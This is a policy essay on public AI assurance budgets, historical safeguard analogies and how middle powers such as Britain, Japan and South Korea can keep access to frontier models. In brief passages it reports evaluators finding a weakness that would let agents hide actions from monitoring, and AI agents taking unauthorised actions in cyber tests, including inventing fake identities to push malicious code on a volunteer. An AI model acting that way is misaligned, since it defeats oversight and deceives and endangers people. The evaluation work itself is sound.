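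### What governments pay for now

Public programmes for testing AI and for assurance research, which looks for ways to show that a system is safe, are small:

| Programme | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Tests and standards | up to $10 million for the year |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce, later the AI Security Institute | Public testing of models | £100 million at its launch in 2023 |
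| UK Alignment Project | Research grants | £15 million at its launch in 2025, later £27 million |
| Safeguarded AI, from the British research agency ARIA | Mathematical guarantees of safety | £59 million |
| The Great Refactor, a proposal published by IFP | Using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of vulnerable code by 2030 | $100 million |

Together these come to roughly $350 million, most of it spread over several years. The four largest American investors in data centres spend that much in less than five hours at their 2026 rate. Jones concluded in a 2025 paper that, under a wide range of assumptions, reducing AI's existential risk would be worth at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, or around $300 billion in the United States. His result depends on the money reducing the risk. The field could hardly absorb that much soon, but it could certainly use more than it gets.

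Public testers can also check claims that a company has no commercial reason to let anyone verify. In October the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators had not verified this. A public institute with enough staff and a legal right of access could verify it.

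### Locks on nuclear weapons

Safeguards invented in the leading country protect the world only if others adopt them. By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who visited the bases were alarmed to find a lone American sentry guarding loaded planes. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic or mechanical locks, known as permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without a code, and later versions disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts.

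The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. By some accounts Washington offered the technology to Moscow in 1971, and the Soviet Union built a similar system. The United States also helped France, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what it could share, so French scientists described their own work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track.

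The United States withheld nuclear lock technology when sharing it might reveal too much about its weapons. China asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared giving away details of American designs. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million on securing Pakistan's nuclear arsenal but did not share its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch.

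Even close allies and the American armed forces did not always want the locks. The Royal Navy objected that they implied its officers might disobey orders, and the Royal Air Force armed its last nuclear bombs with a simple key until 1998. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the US Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. A company worried about falling behind may also be tempted to install a safeguard and leave it switched off.

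### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to cheap alternatives. But other countries kept using CFCs in sprays, and other uses grew, so world production recovered by the mid-1980s.

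Replacing CFCs in refrigerators required new chemicals. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there were a market for them. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs and restricted trade with those that did not join. In March 1988 DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs altogether.

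The economist Eugenie Dugoua compared research on these chemicals with research on other pollutants and found a large increase after the treaty. This suggests that the treaty caused much of the innovation, although some people conclude that it succeeded because substitutes already existed. Early research still mattered, because it let DuPont say with some confidence that substitutes were possible. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries switch, with up to $240 million for the first three years, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Some of the substitutes later turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

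AI safeguards that cost users little can spread without a treaty. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers released a fix that anyone, including people in China, can install. Monitoring every agent or refusing to release an unreliable model is more like replacing CFCs, because a company that does it alone takes on costs its competitors avoid. A leading country can invent such safeguards and publish the methods without giving away its models, but rivals that find them expensive will probably need a common rule, and perhaps financial help, before they adopt them.

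## What capacity behind the frontier is worth to other countries

Most of the countries that would have to adopt such safeguards build no frontier models. They include middle powers with technical and economic weight, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which buy their best AI from American companies or download slightly older models from Chinese ones. A middle power that wants more security can spend money on a domestic model some months behind the best, on computing infrastructure, on experts who test other people's models, or on control of something the leaders need. The value of each option depends on how reliable access to foreign models is. In 2026, several governments learned how reliable their access was.

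### Access to Mythos

Everyone benefits from software repairs made with Mythos Preview, but only an organisation with access can use the model to search its own code for flaws. Anthropic first gave access to about 50 partners in April, and planned to add British banks within days, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). It refused access to the EU's regulators. OpenAI then offered the EU its latest model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan that it would get access to Anthropic's model within two weeks. Japan's government and some of its banks had access by early June, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*.

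The 150 or so organisations Anthropic added on 2 June came from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet the company's security requirements. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* cites a *Financial Times* list that includes France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, India, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The US government intervened on 12 June.

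| Date in 2026 | Decision | Consequence abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Washington bars all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, its version for general use | Anthropic switches both off for every customer |
| 26 June | Washington lets over 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Organisations not on the list still need a licence |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot test it before release |
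| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies have reviewed them | AISI can no longer count on early access |
| 11 October | *The Telegraph* reports that the White House has reversed this | AISI regains early access |
| November | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | Applicants need Anthropic's approval |

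*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order, and ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) describes its partial reversal. The approved companies, at least, could let their foreign employees use the model.

Purchasing power explains little of this pattern. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, and prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40. Any of these governments could afford those prices. The EU has one of the world's largest markets, but Anthropic still refused its regulators in the spring.

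Alliance explains more, since every country on the reported list is on good terms with the United States, though two of them, India and Switzerland, have no defence treaty with it. But good relations did not protect anyone from the June order. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, America's closest intelligence partnership, yet the order shut out its security agencies and even Australians working on AI in the United States, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners, as Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports.

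Expertise helped Britain get access to American models for a while. AISI tested Mythos 5 when only selected American organisations could use it, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In September it missed out on testing Mythos 5.1, although its staff were just as expert. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American explanation for wanting to review models before AISI does: "Because they're American companies".

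Anthropic may also have had a safety reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one, an agent invented fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. Anthropic announced a pause in outside cyber tests the day before it released Mythos 5.1. British officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation at the time.

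Ministers who could reach the right person in Washington seem to have done best. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the October reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Japan had a promise from Bessent but might have joined the June expansion anyway. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the US government also stopped one planned expansion of Project Glasswing, and he expects the government's future decisions to be unpredictable even for allies.

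### What Britain gets from its testers

AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The British science department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. The institute has over 100 technical staff and, by DSIT's count, has tested more than 30 advanced models.

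Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public. Other countries' institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. The EU has that power under its AI Act, but developers are wary of giving a regulator access, and the power may not help with models they keep off the European market.

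Britain has some bargaining power because the American testing centre is weak. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. American developers who want a competent government to examine their models therefore have a reason to keep working with Britain. This may have helped end the September dispute but did not prevent it.

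Some of the AI Security Institute's work needs no special access. For example, it compared released models on cyber tasks to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A government can use such figures to estimate when criminals will have a capability that only vetted defenders have today, and so how quickly its hospitals need to install security patches.

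### Building a national model

South Korea chose a more ambitious course. In August 2025 its government picked five teams to build national models from scratch, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million), aiming for 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. It provides chips and data and eliminates the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped two, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. LG, which stayed in, said its model ranked seventh in the world among open-weight models.

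France has Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 Nvidia chips and published the weights. Mistral says the model ranked second on a popular public ranking of open models that do not reason step by step, a category that excludes the strongest open models. France's defence ministry has signed an agreement to use Mistral's models on computers that France controls, and in the spring of 2026 Mistral was reportedly in talks to supply European banks with a cybersecurity model. French users still lost access to Mythos 5 when the US government cut it off.

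Britain has mostly invested in companies. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* describes Sovereign AI, a £500 million venture fund. The fund's first equity stake was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company. In October ministers added £120 million, partly for robotics and advanced manufacturing. Separately, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Getting near the frontier would take far more money than the state has offered.

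A domestic model is useful as insurance if it is better than what the country could download for free. Suppose losing access to all advanced models would cost a country L a month. A cut-off lasting t months happens with probability p in any year. A foreign open-weight model would avoid a share o of the loss and a domestic model a share d. The domestic model then adds a yearly value of

p · t · L · (d − o)

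If L is £500 million, t is two months, p is 0.5, d is 0.9 and o is 0.8, the domestic model is worth £50 million a year as insurance. If the country has no open-weight model it can use, o is zero and the value rises to £450 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate how heavily the case for a national model depends on whether the government trusts Chinese models and expects Chinese companies to keep publishing them. If the domestic model is worse than the open-weight one, its insurance value is negative.

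The formula leaves out the skills engineers gain by training a large model. They can use those skills to adapt, test and repair other models, and Ding thinks skills of this kind spread a technology through an economy. South Korea may therefore gain something even from the teams it eliminated. A government could get part of that benefit more cheaply by paying its engineers to adapt open-weight models.

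### £500 million of chips or of testers

Computing infrastructure has the advantage that it can run anyone's model. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion, mostly from private investors, for four or five "gigafactories", sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, which showed that many regions wanted a site but not that enough customers would use it.

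Isambard-AI, a smaller supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, or about £41,000 per chip. The table uses this cost per chip and AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year to compare two ways of spending the £500 million in Britain's fund.

| | Computing centre | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | about 12,100 chips | just over eight years of AISI |
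| What a country can do with it | run about 750 copies of a large open-weight model, at 16 chips each | examine most frontier models before release |
| If Washington cuts off access | the chips keep running | the testers cannot see new closed models |
| How the value declines | the chips age over perhaps five years | staff leave, or developers stop cooperating |

The chip estimate may be low, because Germany's JUPITER supercomputer cost about half as much per chip. The estimate also leaves out most of the cost of electricity and staff. Twelve thousand chips would be enough to train a model like Mistral's, but that number is near the bottom of Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 for a frontier training run.

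A mixed purchase makes more sense. Five years of AISI would cost £300 million, and the remaining £200 million would buy about 4,800 chips, enough to run 300 copies of an open-weight model. Ministries and hospitals could use the copies every day and fall back on them in a crisis. AISI's testers could check the model for hidden weaknesses before anyone relied on it.

Such a centre still depends on the United States when it buys its chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. A country worried about another such rule should buy early, since chips it already owns will keep working.

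### ASML and the limits of leverage

The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet machines print the most advanced chips, and the leading countries cannot yet replace those machines. The company took decades to develop them, so no subsidy could quickly give another middle power the same position. If ASML stopped deliveries and maintenance, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would struggle to expand and would eventually have trouble running the machines they have.

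So far, though, the United States has used this leverage more than the Netherlands has. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let an export licence for China lapse in 2019, so ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine there. In 2023 the Netherlands also required licences for some older machines. China accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the controls put much Dutch business at risk.

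A Dutch threat to withhold ASML's machines from American customers would be hard to believe, because the machines contain American parts, including light sources developed in San Diego, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. China can retaliate too. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in the autumn of 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories and European carmakers ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

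ASML did not give the Netherlands better access to Mythos either. Dutch organisations reportedly gained access in the same June expansion as those in other countries, and the export order shut them out ten days later. The leverage is probably most useful in quiet negotiation, for example over how much warning an ally gets before a cut-off. ASML also invested €1.3 billion of its profits in Mistral, a European developer, in September 2025.

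### Galileo as insurance against losing GPS

Europe has paid for this kind of insurance before. In the 1990s its aircraft, ships and phone networks increasingly depended on GPS, the satellite navigation system run by the US armed forces. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it could deny the signal to a region in wartime. European governments also wanted a share of a growing industry. In 2002 they approved Galileo, a civilian system under European control.

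Galileo was at first expected to cost a little over €3 billion to build, much of it privately funded, and to be working by 2008. The private partners could not agree on who would bear the risks, so in 2007 the EU took on the full cost. Galileo began its first services in December 2016. EU budgets for 2007 to 2027 set aside over €19 billion for Galileo and a smaller related system, though this includes running costs and new satellites.

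The American government opposed Galileo at first. Its greatest worry was that an enemy might use the signals. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their civilian signals work together. The EU also changed the design of its secure signal so that the United States could jam it in a war without jamming its own military signal. In return, Europe got a second system that the United States accepted.

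Phones now combine signals from Galileo and GPS, which improves accuracy for everyone. The United States has never denied GPS to Europe, so nobody knows whether Galileo was worth its price as insurance against that. A second system protects against accidents as well as political pressure. The one long failure so far was Galileo's own, in July 2019, when it stopped working for about six days and its users fell back on GPS.

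A national AI model would be harder to justify because it may be out of date within a year, and the country would have to keep paying to replace it, whereas a navigation satellite can remain useful for more than a decade. Galileo also shows that a system meant to reduce one dependence can still involve another. When Europe's rockets were unavailable in 2024, the EU launched four Galileo satellites with SpaceX. A European model trained on Nvidia chips would depend on the United States in much the same way.

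### A shared programme

In Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that democracies should cooperate on AI to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers". No middle power can match the United States or China alone. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in figures cited by Kerry and colleagues, estimates total AI investment at $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. By pooling their money, ten countries that could each spend €500 million on a centre of roughly 10,000 chips could instead build a single centre of 100,000.

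A joint programme could also combine countries' control over scarce inputs. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes much of the fast memory in AI chips, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. Washington would find it harder to dismiss a complaint from all three than from one. But they would have to agree on when to use that leverage, and each has a defence relationship with the United States to protect.

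A joint AI project could run into the same problems as Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Governments argued for years over Galileo's funding, contracts and the location of its control centres. A similar delay would ruin an AI project, because its model could be outdated before the governments had agreed on a site. Members can also lose access to a system they helped fund. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo but lost access to its secure service after Brexit. It then studied building a national system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the idea in 2020.

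A shared laboratory would also add a competitor to the race, which in Gan's model raises the chance of catastrophe. A programme that stayed six months behind the frontier would put little pressure on the leaders, but it would have to compete with free Chinese models of similar quality. A programme close enough to the frontier to replace American models would make American companies hurry.

Middle powers can avoid much of this problem by sharing testing and computing before they try to share a frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain invest in methods for verifying AI agreements and for tracing what AI agents do. This work would help every country and would not require a new frontier model. Several governments could also buy access together and insist on a notice period before any cut-off. A notice period would have helped in June, when their organisations lost the newest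 models overnight.

Hosting data centres may give some governments another source of bargaining power. Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, as a second location for training its models, according to Head Topics. Australia could inspect such a site and control its electricity supply, but it would have no right to use the models trained there unless it negotiated one. It should negotiate before the company builds, while Australia can still refuse the site and the company can still choose another country.
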